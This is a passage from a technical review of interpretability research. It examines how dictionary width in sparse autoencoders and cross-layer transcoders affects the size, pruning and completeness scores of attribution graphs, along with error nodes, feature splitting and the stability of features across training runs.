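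These figures are compatible with the 97.7% agreement that Farnik and colleagues found. Their figure is for single pairs in which the output feature was already active, so it leaves out features that become active after the change. Changing one input feature tests 32 such pairs at once, and if each has an independent 2.3% chance of being an exception, about half of all changes produce at least one exception. Li also removes the feature completely and follows the effect through attention as well as the MLP.

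Li compares two ways of predicting the activations at the next layer. Both calculate how much each feature's score should change, where the score is the encoder's value before TopK. The standard graph adds the predicted changes to the features that were already active:

$$\hat{z}^{standard} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{z}^{margin} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big).$$

Here z denotes the original activations, p the original scores and Δp̂ the predicted changes. P removes every feature that was inactive. The margin graph keeps all the predicted scores and selects the top k again. On layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. With the ReLU pair, the standard graph's error was only 0.075.

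The k² limit does not cover the extra edges, because they lead to features that were inactive. To predict which features will become active, the margin graph needs the slopes from each active input feature to all 32,768 output features. At k = 16, that is up to 524,288 slopes per token instead of 256, and the number doubles when the dictionary doubles in width. The k² limit therefore holds for a graph that describes what the model did on a prompt, but a graph that predicts the effects of an intervention can need more edges as the dictionary gets wider.

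The margin graph's better predictions of features did not improve predictions of the model's output. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the correct verb form in agreement sentences. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for assuming no change. The features that enter and leave add up to a larger change than actually occurs in the model's activations. In the real model, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the inserted activations left that change out. On this task, at least, many of the switches seem to be a product of the TopK rule, and adding edges for them would enlarge the graph without explaining more of the output.

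Edges also combine poorly across layers when the path has to pass through features. Li predicted the effect of a change two layers later by first converting the change into features at the middle layer, which gave an error of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. The error was 0.053 when Li followed the same change through the residual stream, with no dictionary at the middle layer. An edge count for a multi-layer SAE graph can therefore look complete even when most of a change passes outside the edges between features.

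The same closeness to the top-k boundary makes edges differ between training runs. Li trained SAEs of one width from several random starting points and tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's, writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other run. This recovered 85% of the graph's squared weight when all of the other run's features were available, but only 47% when inactive features were excluded. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the boundary reversed 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random 10%.

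Two dictionaries of the same width can thus contain nearly the same connections and still give different sets of active edges on a token. Counting edges therefore requires several training runs at each width, as counting features does. Greater width may not make this problem worse, since the share of activations near the boundary stayed flat across widths in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*.

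## Pruning: how thresholds set the reported size of a graph

A raw attribution graph is too large to read, so researchers publish pruned graphs, which often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The size of a pruned graph depends on the threshold, the raw graph, and how evenly influence is spread across the nodes. Dictionary width can change the last two, so the same threshold can give different node and edge counts at different widths.

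### The influence matrix

Ameisen and colleagues start from the edge weights a_s · w_{s→t}. They take absolute values and divide each one by the total going into the same target:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|a_s\,w_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'}|a_{s'}\,w_{s'\to t}|}.$$

A_{t,s} is the share of t's input that comes from s, ignoring sign. The product of the shares along a path gives the strength of that path, and the influence matrix adds up all the paths between each pair of nodes:

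$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

The series ends because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones. A node's influence is its entry in the output logit's row of B. If the graph has several logits, the method averages their rows, weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

Suppose a graph has a token embedding, an error node and a feature below a single logit. The feature receives 6 from the embedding and −2 from the error node, so its input shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The logit receives 4 from the feature and 1 from the error node, which gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

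| Node | Paths to the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.8 directly | 0.8 |
| Embedding | 0.8 × 0.75 through the feature | 0.6 |
| Error node | 0.2 directly, and 0.8 × 0.25 through the feature | 0.4 |

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk visits it, where the walk starts at the logit and moves backwards, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. The walk always ends at an embedding or an error node, since neither has inputs, so the influences of the embedding and error nodes sum to 1. The total over all three nodes is 1.8, which is the average number of steps in the walk. Keeping 80% of the total influence is therefore not the same as keeping 80% of the model's output.

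Influence is a reasonable way to rank nodes. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and found that its influence predicted the change in the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the logit did. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first.

### Replacement and completeness scores

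Both scores come from the same matrix. With E as the set of token embeddings and t as the logit, Zhuo and colleagues write them as

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\in E} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where f_v is the share of node v's input that does not come from error nodes. The sums for completeness run over the features and the logit, and the logit has a weight of 1.

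In the three-node example, the replacement score is 0.6, the chance that the backward walk ends at the embedding. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.78. The completeness score is higher because paths from the error node through the feature get partial credit, but they get no credit in the replacement score.

Because the method ignores signs, both scores can rise without any improvement in reconstruction. Suppose a wider dictionary replaces the feature with two that contribute 6 and −2 to the logit, each with the same input shares as the original. Together they still contribute 4, and the error node still contributes 1, but the error node's direct share falls from 1/5 to 1/9. The replacement score rises from 0.60 to 0.67 and the completeness score from 0.78 to 0.82. A small rise in either score therefore does not prove that the error nodes contribute less,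 though this example does not establish how often real features split into parts with opposite effects.

### Pruning nodes, then edges

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down, up to a threshold of 80% of the total influence. In the example, 80% of 1.8 is 1.44, and the feature and the embedding add up to 1.4. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode stops before the sum passes the threshold, so it drops the error node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) instead describes taking the smallest set that reaches the threshold, which would keep all three nodes. In a real graph, the two rules differ by one node.

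In the second step, the algorithm recalculates the input shares among the surviving nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target's input by the target's influence. For an edge into a logit, it uses the token's probability instead of influence. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though both figures vary with prompt length. Most of the cut in edges comes from removing nodes. If the remaining nodes are as densely connected as the full graph, keeping a tenth of the nodes leaves a hundredth of the edges, and the edge threshold accounts for the remaining factor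 of five.

These factors vary between studies, so they cannot be used to estimate the size of a raw graph from a pruned one. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar two-step method to an image-generating diffusion model, also with a 98% edge threshold, but pruning there reduces the nodes only about 2.4-fold and the edges about tenfold.

### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four node thresholds. They counted the removed nodes as error when calculating the completeness scores. The last column of the table shows the influence gained at each step divided by the number of nodes added.

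| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness | Average share of influence per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 2.6% |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.36% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.12% |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.05% |

Changing the threshold from the default to 0.95 multiplies the node count by 4.3. The number of features above the cutoff grew by about the same factor in the seven-width sweep on Gemma 2 2B, where the dictionary became 64 times wider. The two counts measure different things, but a difference in threshold between two studies could easily hide an effect of width or be mistaken for one.

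Pruning settings often differ between papers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a default threshold of 0.95 and applies it only to features. Its completeness and replacement scores count only the features that the method has put into named groups. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for making attribution graphs, lets users set both node and edge thresholds. Its worked example uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges.

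The table also shows why the count is sensitive to small changes in the dictionary. A few nodes have a lot of influence and many have very little. Suppose a wider dictionary shifts 10% of the total influence from the top 27 nodes to features far down the ranking. Reaching 80% would then take all the nodes that used to reach 90%, and the graph would grow from 55 nodes to 137, even though most of the computation would still run through the same features.

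A curve of scores against node count is more informative than a count at one threshold. Ameisen and colleagues plot such curves for both nodes and edges by varying the threshold. Their graph evaluation uses 260 short text sequences and compares dictionaries of different sizes and types. Their CLTs for the 18-layer model range from 300,000 to 10 million features. They publish a sample of individual graphs from this evaluation, pairing a CLT with per-layer transcoders, but all have 10 million features, so these graphs cannot show an effect of width.

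### What splitting does under each rule

Suppose one layer of a graph has ten nodes, each with an influence of 0.1, and each feature splits into five parts in a wider dictionary. The effect on the pruned graph depends on whether each feature's parts fire together.

If ten features with an influence of 0.1 each split into five parts, and all the parts fire on the prompt and share their parent's influence equally, the graph has fifty nodes with an influence of 0.02 each. An 80% rule keeps eight nodes before the split and forty after it, while an absolute cutoff of 0.05 keeps all ten before and none after. The sweep over seven widths used an absolute cutoff, and Sarkar and Deka attributed the dip in their count at 65,536 features to splitting.

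If a wider dictionary splits a feature into five parts, and only one part fires on each prompt with the original feature's full influence, the number of nodes and edges in each prompt's graph stays the same. But different prompts use different parts, so the number of distinct features across many prompts can grow up to fivefold.

Some studies use neither rule and keep a fixed number of nodes. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) keeps the top 50 to 800 feature occurrences (one feature at one token) per prompt. Under this rule, feature splitting leaves the count fixed but can change how much of the computation the graph covers.

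| Rule | Before the split | All five parts fire | One part fires per prompt | Distinct features over many prompts, if one part fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cumulative influence | 8 nodes | 40 nodes | 8 nodes | up to 40 |
| Absolute cutoff of 0.05 | 10 nodes | 0 nodes | 10 nodes | up to 50 |
| Fixed budget of 8 nodes | 8 nodes with 80% of the influence | 8 nodes with 16% | 8 nodes with 80% | up to 40 |

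Edges grow faster than nodes. If two such layers are fully connected and all the parts fire, the 80% rule leaves 8 × 8 = 64 edges between them before the split and 40 × 40 = 1,600 after it. The 98% edge threshold does little to limit this growth. When all the edges have equal scores, it keeps 63 of the 64 and 1,568 of the 1,600. The cumulative rules keep a fixed share of the influence, so they keep more nodes and edges when splitting spreads that influence over more of them.

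Real splits probably fall between these cases. The base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found mostly fire on different tokens. If two of the five parts fire on average, the 80% rule keeps about twice as many nodes and four times as many edges. A prompt with several base64 tokens could activate a different part at each one, but this adds no nodes to an attribution graph, because a single feature active at three tokens already counts as three nodes.

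A pruned graph can gain nodes even when L0 stays constant. If one feature splits into five that fire together, four other features must stop firing to keep L0 the same. But if those four had too little influence to survive pruning, losing them does not offset the nodes added by the split.

On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, Chen and colleagues' best method reached a faithfulness of 0.30 with 50 occurrences, 0.35 with 100 and 0.43 with 200. The number a circuit needs also depends on how features are ranked. Some features have little effect alone but matter in combination, and a ranking that accounts for this reached about the same faithfulness with 50 occurrences as simpler rankings did with 75. A wide dictionary could have more of these features if splitting produces parts that are weak individually, and rankings that score each feature alone would then miss more of them.

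### Caps on the number of nodes

Software often limits the graph's size before pruning begins, because the matrix of edges for a long prompt uses too much memory. Ameisen and colleagues suggest building the graph outwards from the logits. At each step, the algorithm finds the inputs of the nodes that currently seem most influential. It stops after a set number of nodes.

A PyPI release of the library, *circuit-tracer*, sets this limit at 7,500 feature nodes by default. Hanna and Ameisen used the same limit for Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 163,840 features in each layer's transcoder. They argue that the excluded nodes are unlikely to matter. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 8,192 for Gemma 2 2B.

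The cap takes effect once the number of tokens times L0 exceeds it. A cap of 7,500 would take effect at 86 tokens for the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, at 32 for the largest Haiku CLT and at 21 for a CLT with an L0 of 360, like the one Zhuo and colleagues trained. Per-layer transcoders can reach the cap sooner because they usually have more active features in total. A 100-token prompt on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, stays below a cap of 8,192 only if each layer has no more than about three active features per token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) puts the practical range of L0 at 10 to 100.

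A cap can hide growth in both the raw and the pruned graph. If two dictionaries both exceed the cap, their raw graphs have the same number of feature nodes, even if one has twice as many active features as the other. For the pruned graph, suppose 6,000 features are active with equal influence, so the 80% rule keeps 4,800. If each of the 6,000 then splits into five parts that fire together, the rule would keep 24,000 of the 30,000 parts without a cap, but with a cap of 7,500 it keeps 80% of 7,500, or 6,000. A fivefold increase then looks like a 25% increase.

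In practice, influence is far more concentrated than this, so a cap removes mostly weak nodes and causes much less distortion in a graph pruned at 80%. The distortion should be larger at loose thresholds such as 95%, where the count depends on the tail of weak nodes. It also grows with width if wider dictionaries spread influence over more features, which is the effect a comparison of widths is meant to detect.

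The scores also depend on how the software treats the missing features. The method of Ameisen and colleagues counts nodes it has not yet explored as error while it estimates influence. If a tool instead drops these nodes before calculating the input shares, their shares are redistributed to the remaining features and both scores come out too high.

### Comparing widths fairly

The two dictionaries should be of the same type, be trained in the same way on the same model, and have the same L0 in use. L0 can affect the scores as well as the counts. Zhuo and colleagues found that their JumpReLU CLT had a higher replacement score than their CLT with a fixed number of features per layer, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. They attribute the higher score to its larger L0, which gives the graph more paths through features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* accordingly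 matches L0 when it compares replacement scores on 30 prompts.

The prompts must also be identical, because graph size varies with the text. He et al. use graph statistics, including the numbers of nodes and edges, to predict whether a line of generated code is correct. With the same dictionary throughout, the number of active features differed between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation. Part of this difference could come from prompt length. They label a line as wrong if it or any earlier line violates the task's requirements, so wrong lines tend to come late in the program. If the prompt for each line includes the code before it, the prompts for wrong lines tend to be longer and have more active features.

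A comparison of graph sizes also needs to use the same rule for choosing which logits to trace. Zhuo and colleagues trace only the most likely next token, while circuit-tracer by default traces up to ten, stopping once they cover 95% of the probability. Explaining more tokens can require more nodes.

With all of this fixed, the most direct way to compare dictionaries is by the number of nodes and edges each needs to reach the same score, with removed nodes counted as error and no cap in effect. Using the same threshold is a weaker control because it fixes only the share of influence kept in the graph, and error nodes count toward that share. A narrow dictionary can reach 80% with few nodes if a handful of error nodes have much of the influence. Matching the score removes this advantage. The score is also hard to interpret without the node and edge counts, since a graph made from all of a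 model's neurons has a replacement score of 1.0.

Two graphs with equal scores can still differ in how faithful they are to the model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features at one layer and compared the effects in later layers of the real model with those in the version that uses the CLT. The agreement was slightly worse for their largest dictionaries, and errors in the size of the effects built up more over several layers. A comparison of widths should therefore include some interventions on the model itself.

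It should also report both the average number of features per prompt and the number of distinct features across all prompts. If the average stays level while the number of distinct features rises, the wider dictionary uses different features on different prompts. If both rise, more features are active together or influence has spread over more of them.

Two public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 426,000 and 2.5 million features, would allow such a test over a sixfold range of widths. Hanna and colleagues list both as ReLU CLTs, so anyone comparing the two CLTs' graphs would first need to check how much their L0 values differ.

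## Error nodes: what wider dictionaries take over

Comparing two graphs with the same score is fair only if the score reflects how much computation the error nodes stand in for. A path traced back from the output stops at any error node, so the graph omits the nodes and edges for the steps that lead to that node.

### Graphs that are small because they are incomplete

Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for a scrambled malware request in which nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes. The graph contains refusal features at the end of the prompt, where the model's answer begins, but doesn't show what activated them.

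Each token has only one error node per layer, far fewer than the active features on an average token. Error nodes can therefore outnumber features at a token only if few features are active there, or if the active ones have too little influence to survive pruning. Ameisen and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because the prompt looks so unlike the CLT's training text.

The problem is milder on ordinary prompts. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which covers replications of the method by researchers at five organisations, reports that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, summarised by Shi and colleagues, the researchers judged that graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

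Error nodes also affect which features survive pruning, because the backward random walk that determines influence stops when it reaches one. If the walk needs four steps to reach the prompt and each step has a 30% chance of landing on an error node, it visits 1.5 features on average and reaches the prompt 24% of the time. If a wider dictionary cuts that chance to 10%, the walk visits 2.4 features on average and reaches the prompt 66% of the time. The total influence of the features three steps back from the output rises from 0.34 to 0.73, so more of them are likely to survive pruning, even though the model's computation has not changed.

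### Scores for larger dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues averaged the replacement and completeness scores of unpruned graphs over 260 short prompts, for dictionaries of several sizes. Adding features brought large but diminishing gains, and switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs brought the biggest improvement. They show these averages in a chart and give numerical scores for only one prompt, comparing two dictionaries with 10 million features each. The CLT scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer transcoders score 0.78 and 0.37. Shi and colleagues quote these as general results, but a single prompt can't show how large the difference usually is.

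The completeness scores are almost equal, so error nodes supply about a fifth of an influential node's input with either type of dictionary. Shi and colleagues suggest that the replacement scores differ because CLT paths are shorter and so meet fewer error nodes. The numbers fit this explanation. If each backward step avoids the error nodes with probability c, a path of n steps avoids them all with probability cⁿ:

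$$0.80^{\,2.2} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.78^{\,4.0} \approx 0.37 .$$

The scores therefore imply paths of about 2.2 steps for the CLT and 4.0 for the per-layer transcoders. On a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7. The gap in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length, and little from how well the dictionaries explain each node's input.

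Short paths are an advantage only if they match the model's own computation. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, trained CLTs on a small Boolean model with a known circuit. The CLTs could rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits with the same output. This would tend to raise the replacement score and remove intermediate nodes, but it would describe the model less accurately.

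In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues removed the error nodes altogether by replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions, then checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. They used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. The share of matches rose with dictionary size and reached 50% for the 18-layer model's largest CLT, which had 10 million features.

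Replacement and completeness scores are hard to compare across models. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their Llama CLT has about a million features, a tenth as many as the largest CLT on the 18-layer model. Their CLTs also leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with an error of about 11.5% for that larger CLT. Their scores are probably higher because the models and prompts differ, so they are not evidence that small dictionaries explain more.

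### More active features or better ones

A dictionary can also score higher because more of its features are active. Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLTs on the same 100 prompts. Each has 32,768 features per layer but uses a different rule to limit how many are active.

| Rule | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
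| TopK, same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK, pooled across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK, pooled across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU CLT has the second-highest replacement score despite having the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger L0. Their explanation is plausible because the score ignores signs, so extra features that cancel one another can shrink the error nodes' share without reducing the error.

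However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of active features. The BatchTopK CLT has 20% fewer active features than the TopK CLT that uses the same number in every layer, and it reconstructs less accurately, yet their replacement scores are practically equal. Like the JumpReLU CLT, the BatchTopK CLT can have more of its active features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. This flexibility could account for some of the JumpReLU CLT's advantage. The pooled TopK CLT has the same flexibility and beats the JumpReLU CLT with 20% fewer active features, which suggests that better reconstruction also helps.

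Zhuo and colleagues calculated these scores at only one width. Scoring the graphs from their width series would show how width affects the scores when L0 stays the same.

Two experiments by Lindsey and colleagues on GPT-2 small give further reasons not to treat the replacement score as a general measure of quality. Adding a linear input-to-output connection to per-layer transcoders lowered the reconstruction error at the same L0 but generally worsened the replacement score, possibly because the connection carries errors from earlier layers forward. Training the transcoders further to match the whole model's output brought the predictions closer to GPT-2's but did not improve the replacement score.

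At equal L0, their CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders with four times as many features per layer. So the type of dictionary can matter more than a fourfold difference in width, although the two types had roughly equal numbers of parameters.

To get a small graph with a high score, Lindsey and colleagues recommend training dictionaries with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, and then pruning the graph. Dictionaries trained to be very sparse gave the smallest graphs before pruning, but scored worse at the same final size.

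### Error that remains at large widths

If wider dictionaries kept reducing the error towards zero, features would eventually replace the error nodes. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that part of the error hardly shrinks. They studied SAEs of different widths on Gemma 2 models and divided each error into two parts:

$$\varepsilon(x) = Bx + r(x).$$

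Bx is the best linear prediction of the error from the activation x, and r(x) is the rest, called nonlinear error. Features missing from the dictionary should contribute to the linear part, because a linear map can partly recover a feature's contribution from x if the model represents that feature as a direction. Across SAEs, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the error, and it explained less in wider SAEs.

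At a fixed L0, the linear part of the error shrank as SAEs became wider, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. This pattern held at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which have the most SAEs to compare. At other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat, but there are fewer SAEs to measure the trend.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total unexplained share of the variance as a function of width m. Shi and colleagues give the fit as

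$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}.$$

The formula gives an error of 31% at 16,384 features and 22% at about a million. This 64-fold increase in width cuts the width-dependent term by almost three-quarters, but the total error by less than a third. At a million features, the constant makes up about 85% of the error. Features would therefore take over much of what they can from the error nodes at moderate widths, and further widening would mostly add features without reducing the error much.

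These SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, so the result applies most directly to sparse feature circuits. It only suggests what might happen in attribution graphs, because their error nodes come from transcoders. The power law that Zhuo and colleagues found for CLTs has no constant term, but their series is too short to rule one out. Over the same widths (8,192 to 32,768), the formula for Gemma stays within 1% of a pure power law with an exponent of −0.13, close to their −0.16.

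Shi and colleagues point out that the constant is extrapolated beyond the widths measured. It applies to one way of training SAEs and is not proof that every dictionary must leave this error. They also warn that the part a linear map misses may not consist only of nonlinear features.

To find out what the nonlinear part contains, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. They take this as a sign that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small. They also tried a stronger method of choosing the active features, which lowered the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main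 cause of the nonlinear error.

The activations may also contain a dense component that no small set of features can describe. Gao and colleagues proposed this to explain a similar constant in their SAE experiments. Shi and colleagues report that error scaled as width to the power −0.04 on random Gaussian data, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 small. A component that resembled random noise would therefore stay in the error nodes at almost any practical width.

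The nonlinear part still affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A graph that dropped the nonlinear error as noise would fail to explain some of the model's behaviour.

Large and small SAEs also fail on mostly the same tokens. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the variation in a large SAE's error from token to token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a constant. So widening tends to shrink the error everywhere, and a token with unusually high error at one width will probably still have unusually high error at the next. If transcoders behave the same way, a wider dictionary may not help much with prompts like the scrambled malware request.

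### Larger dictionaries under perturbation

In their perturbation tests, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token in the 18-layer model and in a version that uses CLT features, with the error terms held constant. They changed a feature in an early layer in one set of tests, and added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream in others.

One layer after the change, the effects in the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got worse with each further layer. The direction of the effects was about equally accurate for CLTs of all sizes, with signs of a slight decline in the largest. Errors in the size of the effects became very large after several layers and were worse for larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries had better graph scores, but their responses to changes were no closer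 to the original model's.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the CLT version keeps the normalisation factors fixed, while the original model rescales its activations after a change. The constant error terms may explain why width makes this worse. In a narrow dictionary, they keep more of the activation constant, which limits how far a change can spread. A wider dictionary has more of the activation in features that can respond, so mistakes in their responses can build up more. This is a guess, but if it is right, the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the wider dictionary's features are worse.

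Holding the error constant causes mistakes because the real error changes when earlier activations change. In Li's agreement test on Pythia-70M, combining the exact feature activations at the next layer with the old error term gave an average error of 0.269 logits, about as bad as assuming that the intervention had no effect. A graph could contain every edge between features and still predict poorly, because the missing edges into the error nodes also matter.

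### Complexity uncovered or complexity added

The extra nodes in a wider dictionary's graph may reveal computation that was hidden in the error nodes, or they may add complexity by splitting features or representing steps that the model doesn't take.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example of a feature with no counterpart in the model. The model computes the absolute value of each input number, using two neurons per number:

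$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, much more common, so that it made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature for this input, and the three features that would normally fire on it stopped doing so. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. The dictionary now has a feature that the model doesn't have, and the graph for that input has two fewer nodes.

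Olah varied the sparsity penalty and how often the input was repeated, but not the dictionary width. Wider dictionaries have more room for false features, so they may learn more of them. In this example, the false feature disappeared when training included an extra penalty that made the transcoder's Jacobian match the model's.

Researchers could tell the two kinds of growth apart by measuring how many nodes from each dictionary are needed to reproduce a fixed share of the original model's behaviour. They would plot faithfulness against circuit size, as is done for sparse feature circuits, but would also set all the error terms to their average values. The dictionaries would need to have the same L0.

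Suppose a narrow dictionary needs 60 nodes to reproduce 50% of the behaviour and cannot reproduce more without its error terms. If a wider dictionary also needs 60 nodes for 50% but reaches 80% with 150, the other 90 nodes account for behaviour that the narrow dictionary's features could not reproduce. If the wider dictionary instead needs 120 nodes to reach 50%, the extra 60 nodes add complexity without reproducing more of the behaviour. Both could happen in the same graph, so the whole curve of behaviour reproduced against node count is more useful than the count at one level.

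The 50% match in next tokens is the closest existing measurement, but it was made with every active feature kept, so it doesn't show how many features are needed to reproduce the behaviour. It does show that reproducing the behaviour without error terms is hard, because errors build up across layers. A comparison of dictionary widths may have to start with a low share of the behaviour that even the narrowest dictionary can reproduce.

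The test should include altered inputs as well as ordinary prompts. Olah's false feature gives the right output on the repeated input with one node instead of three, so it would look like an improvement. Changing one of the three numbers would show whether the transcoder still computes each absolute value separately, as the model does.

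## Feature splitting and grouping: which added nodes are new

Measuring how much of a model's behaviour a graph reproduces can show whether a wider dictionary's extra nodes account for more of that behaviour, but not what they represent. Some may represent things for which the narrower dictionary had no feature. Others may be pieces of a feature it already had, or copies of one feature at several layers.

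### Twelve prompts and no shared feature

Ameisen and colleagues often label a feature "say X" because it pushes the model towards a particular word. To check such a label, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but every feature fired on only some of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

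Splitting would explain this. A wide dictionary might have one feature for "during" before the name of a war and another for "during" before a meal. The test covers one word and gives no figure for the trend, so it can't show how fast generality falls with width. Haiku itself may also have several mechanisms for choosing "during", in which case a single feature would misdescribe the model.

Ameisen and colleagues note that a smaller CLT might give more general features but would capture less of the computation.

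### Absorption and its effect on edges

When a specific feature absorbs part of a general one's role, the general feature no longer covers those cases. It ends up representing something like U.S. cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

Suppose a "U.S. city" feature feeds a later "United States" feature, and a "New York" feature feeds a later "Broadway" feature. Before absorption, both city features are active on a prompt about New York. After absorption, only "New York" is active, and it has to feed both later features. The graph for this prompt loses one node and the edges leading into it, while the remaining node gains an outgoing edge. Across the whole dictionary, however, the number of connections rises, because "United States" used to need one input for all cities and now needs one from "U.S. city" and one from each city feature that has absorbed it. With 50 such features, it needs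 51 connections.

Small changes in wording change many of the active features, although absorption may not be the main cause. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the SAE features active on a noun before and after adding up to five adjectives. Typically 20 to 60% of the noun's features switched off, and more did so with each added adjective. Features therefore don't combine simply, as they would if "yellow shovel" kept the features of "shovel" and added some for yellow.

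Such losses would occur if a specific feature absorbed a general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, whose training is meant to protect general features, showed similar trends. Bolik and colleagues also looked at lost features that had been active in an earlier layer. At the noun, about 80% of them had encoder values close to zero, so the adjective had not strongly suppressed them. Two graphs of nearly the same object can therefore differ in many nodes, and counting distinct features across prompts will overstate how many different things the model is doing.

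### Features that a second training run finds again

If a feature reflects something in the model, training from a different random start should find it again. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski tested this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B by training two TopK transcoders at each of five widths, with 64 active features per token. In the table, a feature is stable if the other run has a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. It is a neuron feature if both vectors pass the same threshold with those of a single MLP neuron.

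| Width | Stable features | Stable neuron features | Stable features' share of activations | Neurons with a matching feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% | 78.3% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 24.9% | 86.7% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% | 89.9% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% | 93.3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% | 93.0% |

The widest transcoder has about a million more features than the narrowest but only 12,200 more stable ones, about one for every 80 features added. The last fourfold increase in width raised the stable count by 8%. Of the 64 features active on a token, about 19 are stable at the smallest width and 9 at the largest. The raw graph would have the same number of nodes at this layer at both widths, but about half as many would be reproducible at the largest.

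Shabalin and Piotrowski emphasise that most stable features are neuron features, which suggests that transcoders mainly rediscover units the model already has. But about 9,300 of the 12,200 stable features added by increasing the width match no single neuron, and at the largest width such features make up slightly more than half of all stable features. They are the best candidates in the sweep for something new, though they fire rarely and account for only about 3% of activations.

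The plateau at 93% is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because the layer has a fixed number of neurons and the share with a match could not have kept growing. The measure also compares only decoder vectors, which helps explain why the share holds steady at the largest width while the total number of neuron features, stable or not, falls from 14,200 to 11,500.

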